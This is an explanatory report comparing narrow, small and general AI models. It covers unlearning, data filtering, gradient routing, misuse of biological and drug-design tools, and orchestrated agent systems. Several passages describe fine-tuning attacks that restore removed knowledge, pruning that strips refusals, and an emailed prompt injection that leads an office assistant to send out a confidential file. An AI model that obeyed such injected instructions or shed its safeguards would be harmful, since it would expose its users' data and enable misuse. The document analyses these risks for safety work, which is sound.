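This method narrows a network only if the wanted and unwanted skills use different units. Michaud and colleagues tested this in networks that had learned two separate composite skills on the switch task. They pruned each network as far as they could without permanently losing one skill. With a little training, they could often still recover some of the other skill, though how much varied between networks.

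They got better results when, before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty on the total size of each unit's weights, which pushes whole units towards zero. After this, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill, no matter how many units they removed.

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with other ways of making a network that recognises only even handwritten digits. They started from a network that recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and required the smaller networks to reach 97%. Pruning reached this target with fewer units and fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Of the three methods, only pruning could reach it consistently with fewer than 25 hidden units.

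Michaud and colleagues' most realistic test used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and the narrow task of predicting Python code. They pruned the model and retrained it on Python. For comparison, they trained new models from scratch on Python and distilled others from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models did substantially better than both. The researchers call this result tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model. The comparison also leaves out Meta's original training of Llama-3.2-1B. Only the pruned models started from that training, so the comparison is useful mainly to someone who already has a suitable general model.

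When the researchers removed parts of Llama at random, the retrained model did about as well as when they removed the parts with the lowest scores, so the scores had evidently not identified "Python units" to keep. The pruned model's skill at Python probably came more from the retraining, and from knowledge spread throughout the network, than from careful selection.

Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, so a model that could still write passable French would have scored just as well. The experiment shows how to make a smaller model that is good at Python, but not whether that model is narrow.

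They end by asking whether a general model's ability consists of many separate skills or comes from a single general method of reasoning. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to extract the few they want. If there is a single method, a narrow model that matches a general one may be much harder to make. The Llama result is compatible with either answer, since a skill can be separate and still be spread across thousands of units.

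Lowering the precision of the weights changes a model even less than pruning does. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits and can round it to fit in four, which leaves only 16 possible values. If those values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25. At four bits per weight, the 3.8-billion-parameter "Model A" would shrink from 7.6 gigabytes to about 1.9, plus a little for the information needed to convert the values back. It would have the same layers and number of parameters and could attempt the same tasks, though usually a little less accurately.

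### Filtering the training data

Developers can also prevent a model from learning about a subject by removing it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A more selective version sent some of these documents to a classifier, which could keep the harmless ones.

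The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no apparent loss on unrelated subjects. When they had to rate each possible answer to the biology questions separately, they did no better than chance. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically failed within a few hundred steps.

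But these models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and did well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a model with a search engine could recover many of those facts.

Filtering is also less useful for preventing bad tendencies than for withholding knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works when an ability depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Rudeness doesn't depend on such facts, and a model can learn it from almost any part of its training data.

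Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Removing the rest deprives the model of harmless training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists damage to the dataset among the drawbacks of filtering.

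Developers can lose less by removing words instead of whole documents from the training text. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They replaced medical words with a blank marker and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The word-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly below normal on biology.

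After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical words removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford had also expected that a model might need to know about medicine to learn to decline such questions, but they think the filtered model only had to learn to tell familiar material from unfamiliar.

A filtered model is still a general-purpose model, but it lacks knowledge of one subject. The developer has to list every subject the model shouldn't learn. Someone who trains a report sorter from scratch doesn't need such a list, because the sorter learns only about reports.

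### Unlearning, and why it fails

Most developers who want to remove a skill already have a finished model. Unlearning methods train such a model to do badly on the unwanted subject while preserving its other abilities. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals in a random direction when it processes text on that subject.

The change is easy to reverse. Shilov and colleagues tested this with biology articles from Wikipedia. A model treated with RMU needed only 50 steps of fine-tuning to get back to the level of an untreated model, while a model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects needed 350.

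In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that this happens even when unlearning seems to have worked perfectly. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until almost no difference remained. They also trained a new, randomly initialized model to copy the oracle in the same way.

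All three models now behaved alike, but when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the new model and the oracle, which learned at about the same rate. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. Testing a model's outputs therefore can't show that it has lost a skill, because a model that has merely stopped using the skill can give the same answers.

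The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to suppress the unwanted skill in a model and then distil that model into a new one. The student copies the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so the hidden skill mostly stays behind. This costs nearly as much as training from scratch. A cheaper method, which Lee and colleagues call UNDO, damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

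Distillation then repairs the damage. A small α keeps most of the old weights, so the model needs little repair. As α approaches 1, the old weights disappear, the removal becomes more durable and the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much compute as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

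Results on a real model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to insufficient repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on.

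The teacher also has to be good at everything else. *DUET* (2026), which proposes a different way to distil unlearning, reports that when a teacher's unlearning had gone too far, a student copied its poor general knowledge and other faults.

### Planning for removal

Developers can make a skill easier to remove by deciding during training where the model stores it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the updates each example would normally make, so that examples of one kind change only a chosen part of the network.

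Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, and articles labelled as biology updated only those parts. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

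The resulting model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, even though it had trained on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model trained on data from which the researchers had removed all four subjects took the same number of steps. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

Routing can also cope with labelling errors, which are a serious problem for filters. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Most of the unlabelled Spanish had apparently ended up in the reserved parts because they were already the best at handling it. But the models were tiny, and the researchers measured only how well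 they predicted text. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

Two later papers extend the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each of several subjects its own removable module, so a company could train one model and enable the virology module only for approved laboratories. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to behaviour instead of knowledge. It uses two adapters. When the training program detects unwanted behaviour, it updates only the adapter meant to absorb that behaviour.

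Another option is to work against a subject throughout training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one also trained with these extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In their smallest models, the ratio was only three to one.

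These figures make filtering look much weaker than it did in *Deep Ignorance*. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can learn quickly. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts. The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate (the size of each training step) that undid each model's filtering fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate. A claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without details of the attack and the test.

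Even 300 million tokens is not a large amount of fine-tuning. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They think suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The public dataset and test questions they used, which are fairly harmless, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. No one yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

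## Does being narrow or small limit the harm a model can do?

Suppose a bank trains a model from scratch to score card payments for fraud. The model receives thirty numbers that describe a payment and returns a score between 0 and 1. A thief who steals a copy can get only scores from it. The model can't empty an account because it has no connection to the payment system, and it contains no other knowledge to misuse because it was trained only on payment data.

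Limits on what the model knows, what it can output and what it can operate protect the bank. Training on one task usually sets the first two limits, and the owner controls the third. A thief could still run planned payments through the model to find out which ones look normal, because a narrow model is useful to anyone who wants its one task done, whatever their reason.

Being small imposes none of these limits. "Model A", a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, fits on a laptop and will write about almost any subject. Small size limits harm only if it makes a model less capable, and small models have quickly become more capable.

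### When the task itself is dangerous

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues experimented with a drug-design model that normally proposes molecules with good predicted properties, including low toxicity. The researchers changed it to favour high toxicity instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-discovery methods, in less than six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

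Nobody made or tested any of these molecules, so the new ones may be less poisonous than the model predicted. Making them would also take skills, equipment and materials that the model doesn't supply. But the experiment shows how easily someone can redirect a narrow design tool. The model's narrow scope didn't prevent this, because designing toxic molecules requires the same knowledge as avoiding them.

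Models trained on biological data have the same problem. A model that predicts how strongly two proteins bind can help design an influenza treatment, but *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* warns that the same ability could help someone make a virus more dangerous. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, calls such tools "narrow but highly capable".

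The centre and the research institute RAND have rated 57 of the leading biological tools by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. The other 29 fell into neither group, so the danger comes from particular tasks rather than from biology in general. One advantage of narrow tools is that an assessor can rate each one by what it does.

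Few developers have acted on such ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, are fully open source. It also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. The number of tools is also growing fast. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

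Developers could screen the requests a tool receives and the designs it produces, or restrict who may use it. Google DeepMind, for example, gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein-design model. Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but this is harder for a narrow tool than for a chatbot. A chatbot can handle most requests with little training data about viruses, whereas a model for designing vaccines probably needs much more.

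Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra worries more about open-source tools and data, many of them from universities, than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access to protect their business.

Narrow models that imitate people cause more ordinary kinds of harm. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND position paper, cites a study in which listeners recognised synthetic speech only about 60% of the time. Some of the models that generated such speech had fewer than ten million parameters. People were about as bad at spotting faces generated by another small model. An early app for making fake nude pictures of real people also used a lightweight image model. Each of these models does one task and runs on cheap hardware, and it causes harm by doing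 that task well.

### Small models are catching up

Puri measured how quickly small language models are improving, using the scores of more than 5,000 downloadable models on a public leaderboard. Each model had taken the same six tests, which covered subjects such as maths, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had reached a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35%, this size shrank about tenfold in a year.

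This matches another estimate, the "densing law", under which a model's capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Over a year, that gives

2^(12/3.5) ≈ 10.8

However, both estimates depend on benchmarks, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on them. Other comparisons suggest slower progress. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. A tenfold improvement in about three years is a doubling every 11 months.

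Small models have improved partly because developers train them for longer. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest score that developers can realistically reach with a given amount of training compute. On four of the six tests that Puri used, this limit hardly changed from one generation of models to the next. It kept rising in maths and rose less in instruction following.

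As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so 10²⁴ operations can train either a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens or a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion. The smaller model can run on a laptop. If the results of Zhang and colleagues hold, a cap on training compute would still restrict what small models can do on most of these tests, but a rule based on the number of parameters would not.

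Size still limits how many facts a model can store. A model can't deduce the year a particular contest began, for example, so it has to store that date. According to earlier research that Li cites, language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or 3.6 by a later estimate. At 2 bits per parameter, "Model A" could store 7.6 billion bits, just under a gigabyte, however well its developers trained it.

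Li tested 93 downloadable models on questions that ranged from well-known facts to the work of rarely cited computer scientists. Larger models scored higher, and Li's figures imply that ten times as many parameters added about 15 percentage points. Newer models scored hardly higher than older ones of the same size, with a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month that is too small to distinguish from zero. If knowledge had become as compressible as reasoning, scores would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

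Small size therefore protects somewhat against harm that requires many obscure facts. But a search engine can supply the missing facts, just as it can for a model trained on filtered data. Fraud and propaganda need fluent writing more than obscure facts. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which downloadable models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group, and about as persuasive as many larger models.

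Puri also estimated the computing power needed to repeat several past campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice fraud and fake images, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Second-hand chips worth a few thousand dollars would have been enough. Legitimate work such as protein-structure prediction, call transcription and spam detection needed more computing power than the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much of that work. Puri assumes that models of this size could carry out the campaigns convincingly, but admits that this is not fully proven.

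### How long does the protection last?

If small or freely available models are only a few months behind the frontier, their weakness is a temporary safeguard. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

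Open-weight models are not necessarily small, and the largest in Li's study had 1.6 trillion parameters. The four months show how soon the public can download models with near-frontier abilities, but a company or a criminal group might still need expensive hardware to run them. In August 2025, Epoch AI separately estimated that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

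The delay also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists longer delays for cybersecurity and for working out how to assemble furniture from photographs.

| Models compared with the closed frontier | What the tests measured | Delay | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models of any size | Many abilities combined | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight models of any size | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
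| Open-weight models of any size | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that run on one gaming card | General language-model benchmarks | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

The true delays may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. A measured delay of four months would then really be about eight months.

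Even twice the estimated delay leaves little time for countermeasures. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its new frontier model can restrict access, but it can expect models with a similar ability to run on gaming computers within a year or two. The delay is probably longest for abilities that depend on rare knowledge, because small models acquire these most slowly.

### Do smaller models behave worse?

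Shrinking a model can also change how truthful it is and which requests it refuses. Small models contain fewer facts than large ones, so they have more occasions to make something up. Li gives an example from a large model, GPT-4o, which in May 2024 had learned of a Chinese hacking contest called Hackergame but invented the names of its challenges.

Having more gaps in its knowledge doesn't make a model less truthful if it admits them. Li's main scores don't measure whether a model does this, because they count only correct answers. An answer of "I don't know" gets the same score as an invented one.

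A smaller speech recognition model can invent less text than a larger one. On recordings without speech, Whisper small (tested by Aparin and colleagues) and large-v3-turbo (tested by Zolkepli) both wrote text less often than the larger large-v3. All three did badly, and the tests don't show how accurately they transcribe real speech.

Refusals are easier to lose, at least in principle, because pruning aims to keep only the units that matter for the wanted task. If the task is writing Python, pruning will remove a unit that only helps the model refuse dangerous requests. Retraining on ordinary Python doesn't train the model to refuse again. Rounding the weights changes the whole model slightly but doesn't single out units, so it probably does less damage to refusals.

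Such a loss can be hard to see in an average score. Suppose one in every 1,000 test questions is a dangerous request, and the original model refuses 99% of these. If the smaller model refuses only half, its overall score falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. The developer would probably treat this as noise, so refusals need their own test after every round of compression.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the model can output. It doesn't matter for the bank's fraud model, which has no requests to refuse. A small chatbot that anyone can download should refuse some requests, but its refusals offer weak protection against a determined person, who can usually remove them with a little fine-tuning. The loss would most affect ordinary users who never tamper with the model, such as someone in distress who asks the assistant on their phone for dangerous advice.

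*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models for most steps in an automated workflow, but large models for the hardest cases, including "safety-critical judgment requiring nuanced understanding". This is design advice rather than a measurement, but it is notable because the survey otherwise strongly favours small models.

### How narrow parts form a general whole

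Developers can combine narrow models into a system that handles tasks none of them could handle alone. A program called an orchestrator coordinates the models. For example, a customer might phone an insurer about a damaged car. The orchestrator sends the recording to a transcriber, the photographs to a model that identifies damage, and both results to a model that estimates the cost of repair. A fourth model then writes the reply.

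In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper hosted by the chip-maker Nvidia, Belcak and colleagues argue that most AI agents should use small models and call a large one only for general reasoning or open conversation. They say many agents now send every request to one large language model, even though most of the requests are simple and repetitive. Long instructions restrict the large model to a small part of what it can do, so they argue that a small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough.

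The paper describes orchestrators in which ordinary program code decides which model to call and in what order, and others in which a language model decides as it goes. Suppose there are ten tools and a job takes five steps. A fixed program might always use the same sequence, which engineers can test. A language model that may call any tool at any step can choose from 100,000 (10⁵) sequences, and testing the ten tools separately doesn't test any of those sequences.

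Belcak and colleagues also describe how to replace a large model gradually. Developers record the agent's requests and the answers it receives, remove private data, and group similar requests into tasks. For each task, they choose a small model and fine-tune it on the examples. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. They repeat the process as the work changes. The resulting models are narrow in use, but most would still be small general-purpose models with much of their earlier knowledge intact.

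A common objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better. Belcak and colleagues reply that a well-designed agent divides its work into steps so simple that this wider understanding adds little. That may be true of performance, but wider understanding can also help a model notice that something is wrong. If a caller mentions that the brakes failed before a crash, a model that only estimates repair costs will not suggest warning other drivers.

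### Microsoft's security system

Microsoft has built a compact model for cybersecurity called MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says it beat Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose frontier model, by 12 percentage points on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills, at half the cost (Kobsik, 2026, *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*).

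The small model's result depended on MDASH, a system that coordinates several models and sends hard tasks to OpenAI's large reasoning models. The comparison was therefore between one frontier model and a system that included others. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much the small model contributed without knowing how many tasks went to the large models and what the score would have been without them.

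MDASH also shows why a system made mostly of specialists can still have the risks of a general-purpose model. Suppose specialists handle 90% of the tasks and a general-purpose model handles the other 10%. Tests of the specialists don't cover those remaining tasks, which are the hardest and may also be the ones where a mistake matters most. The system also depends on correctly judging which tasks are hard, because a hard task misjudged as easy goes to a model that can't do it.

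General-purpose agents can also make dangerous narrow tools easier to use. Biological tools usually require expertise to choose and run, which has kept some people from misusing them. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, cites evaluations in which language-model agents could already choose and operate several such tools. The evaluations covered only the first steps of the work and don't show that a novice could finish it. The forum also expects that agents may increasingly help people imitate restricted tools or restore abilities that developers had filtered out.

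### What is gained and what is lost

Separate parts are easier to inspect. If the insurer's system makes a bad offer, an engineer can read the transcript, the list of damage and the cost estimate, and see where the mistake began. One large model might not produce these as separate results. The engineer can also replace a faulty transcriber without retraining the rest, although any part that uses its output needs retesting. Suleyman argues for replaceable models on commercial grounds, saying Microsoft would not have to rely on a single family of models.

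The insurer can also give each part only the permissions it needs. The transcriber doesn't need the internet, and the model that writes replies doesn't need access to payments. If someone tricks the reply model with an instruction hidden in an email, it can write a bad reply but can't send money. A single agent with access to everything could also send money.

Permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. An office assistant might have one part that reads incoming email, another that searches company files, and a third that sends messages. Each part could pass its own tests, and the assistant could still follow a stranger's emailed instruction to find a confidential file and send it out. The company could prevent this by allowing the third part to write only to colleagues, but only if someone considers how the parts work together.

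Errors also accumulate. If each of five steps is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%

In practice, errors are often not independent, because each part of a system works with the previous part's output. For example, developers may have tested a summarising model only on correct transcripts. If it then receives a transcript containing an invented sentence, it may summarise that sentence accurately, as designed, and still produce a wrong summary.

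A model that handles only one step of a task also can't judge the purpose of the whole task. For example, a model that translates short messages can't tell whether they belong to a charity appeal or a fraud. A chatbot that received the entire plan might refuse to help. Dividing work among specialized models can therefore remove a safeguard, unless the orchestrator or a separate monitor checks the whole task.

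### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, who proposed separate AI services instead of one all-purpose agent, sees a general system made of narrow parts as the goal rather than the problem. No single service needs all the abilities of the whole. The insurer's system, a modest example, can settle a claim, but none of its parts has any use for more computing power or any way to resist being switched off, and the process ends when the customer gets an answer.

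This is a good reply to the claim that a system becomes an uncontrollable agent simply by being able to do many things. It is less helpful against misuse, because a criminal can combine services as easily as an insurer can. It also works only if the component that chooses the steps is limited. If that component is fixed code, engineers can read it and know what the system will attempt. If it is a frontier model, it can use every service it may call, and the whole system may be general, capable and autonomous even though nearly all its parts are narrow.

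Companies seem to be moving towards orchestrators that combine cheap specialists with frontier models. Kobsik mentions that Anthropic modelled this approach for Claude Fable 5 and that the company Sakana built a product, Fugu, around it. Such a system could use the frontier model only to answer one hard question, while fixed code checks the answer and decides what to do with it. The large model would be as hard to test as before, but it would act as one of Drexler's services, and the code around it would limit the harm its mistakes could do.

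## How much performance do narrow and small models give up?

Specialised models are usually at least as accurate as prompted frontier models when a task has a fixed set of answers and plenty of labelled examples, and many beat them by several percentage points. On tasks that need wide knowledge, general-purpose models have often overtaken specialists that were briefly ahead. Frontier models change so fast that a specialist's win over GPT-4 is weak evidence of how that specialist would do against the models of 2026.

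Most specialist models in recent studies are fine-tuned general models, so these studies are better evidence about specialisation and small size than about narrowness in the strict sense.

### Tables of numbers

Banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each fact. For decades, the usual way to make predictions from such tables was with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the floor area below 60 square metres?", that ends in a prediction. Boosting adds small trees one at a time and trains each new tree h to predict the errors that remain:

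new prediction = old prediction + η × h(x)

The number η keeps each correction small. Suppose the trees so far predict a price of €200,000 for a flat that sold for €230,000, and the next tree predicts the €30,000 error exactly. With η = 0.1, the prediction rises by only €3,000, to €203,000. The trained model is about as narrow as a model can be, because it learns from one table to predict one column.

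The main rivals to boosted trees are pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, from Prior Labs. The developers train TabPFN once, on artificial tables. A user then gives it some labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it fills in the missing column without changing its parameters. The newest version is small, with 220 million parameters, but it is more general than a boosted-tree model because it works on any table, while a boosted-tree model is made for one.

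By mid-2025, boosted trees no longer had a clear lead. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that neural networks did as well as the trees or better, as did pretrained models on small datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) ran a harder comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets. Pretrained models were significantly better than the rest on half of the datasets and matched the best conventional model on another 20%, but they clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets. They tended to do badly when a dataset had more than 100,000 training rows or when the test covered groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country.

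In September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* reported that Prior Labs' latest models ranked first on seven benchmarks. On the benchmark from *Beyond IID*, these models beat the best conventional model, a tuned neural network, in 79% of the tests. Tuned neural networks still led on large datasets, new groups and predictions about later dates. However, on tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on new groups and later dates.

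Prior Labs sells access to these models, and several of its employees worked on *Beyond IID*, so independent tests would be welcome. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared an earlier version, TabPFN-3, with CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees. TabPFN-3 did better on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers default, and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender then loses.

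The narrowest kind of model has therefore lost its lead on small and medium tables, but the new leader is also a small model. *Beyond IID* doesn't include a chatbot, so it doesn't show how a frontier language model would do on the same tables.

### Sorting text

For text, the usual comparison is between a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples and a large one given only written instructions (a prompt). In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 papers in which researchers had built a model to label, score or rank text. They replaced each model with Jev, a general model from the company TypeSafe that takes a question with a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. Jev saw the papers' own definitions of the labels but no training examples.

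Jev matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets. After allowing for chance, it was better on 8, worse on 30 and not clearly different on 8. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because 8 of the 12 successes were against methods that had not been trained on the task's labels. When the original method had been trained on those labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4 of 38 test sets. Three rival products, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, showed a similar pattern.

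The table gives some of the results. All scores are out of 100, but the measures differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Possible answers | Jev, with a prompt | Original method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a summary is factually correct | 2 | 77.4 | 65.7 |
| Finding the subject of a scientific paper | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Spotting harmful life advice | 2 | 78.4 | 96.5 |
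| Labelling the role of each sentence in a court judgment | 7 | 52.0 | 77.0 |
| Naming the relation between two things in a text | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| Marking essays | A scale for each of three criteria | 20.6 | 69.1 |

Šuppa and Kopčan blame 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly on rules that the human labellers followed but that a label's name doesn't reveal. In one collection of hate speech, labellers used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the labellers had given it to 150. A model trained on the labellers' decisions can learn such a rule even if nobody wrote it down.

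This is probably only a partial explanation. When the researchers added the missing rules to Jev's instructions, its scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, whereas a full automatic search for better questions added 14.4. Jev also did worse when there were many possible answers. It typically reached 87% of the original method's score with at most ten possible answers, but only 61% with a hundred or more.

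A modest number of examples closed most of the gap between Jev and the original methods. With 500 labelled examples for training and some more for checking, the search for better questions closed 72% of the gap in the typical case. Fine-tuning a small language model on the same examples closed 59%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, closed 97%. On these tasks, the best use of the examples was therefore to specialise a fairly large general model rather than a small one.

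Other recent studies mostly agree that fine-tuning beats prompting:

- *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared a fine-tuned Llama model of three billion parameters with Claude Opus 4.6 and several GPT-5 models on two datasets. Claude was the best of the prompted models when it saw five examples, but it finished 3.7 and 3.3 points behind Llama.
- *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a user's question was too ambiguous to answer. A small fine-tuned model, Granite-4.0-micro, was right 92.4% of the time. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, managed about 79%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did no better.
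- *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) sorted reports of political violence by type. Three fine-tuned models with between 110 million and 8 billion parameters beat Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek V3, which are far larger.

General models compare better with fine-tuned ones when the labels have their everyday meanings. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that nearly all prompted language models did at least as well as a fine-tuned one at judging whether a text was positive or negative. The fine-tuned model beat most of them at identifying genres and topics, where the right answer depended on detailed guidelines.

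The result can also depend on which frontier model the researchers choose. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested how well models detect signs of anxiety in social media posts, using F1, a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect). The better of two frontier models scored 0.846 and the other, GPT-5.6 Luna, about 0.806. A fine-tuned model with 110 million parameters scored 0.831, so it could have looked better or worse than frontier models if only one of them had been tested.

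### Medicine and finance

General-purpose models have several times outperformed models built for one profession. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained on financial and general text. Before the end of the year, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4 had beaten it on several published tests of financial language. In medicine, Google's Med-PaLM 2 correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. A few months later, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 by improving only the prompts.

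Nobody seems to have rerun either comparison with models from 2026, but BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 would almost certainly lose. Their defeat is evidence that extra training on a profession's texts gives only a temporary advantage when the next general model will have been trained on most of the same texts. Both were large language models that could write about many subjects, so the results aren't evidence that a chatbot would predict defaults better than a boosted tree.

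Private information may give narrow models a more lasting advantage. The law firm CMS describes a model that a hedge fund trained on how its investment staff work, and says it made almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models. CMS doesn't name the fund, so outsiders can't check the figure. But private data could plausibly explain the result, since frontier models can't learn from records their developers never had.

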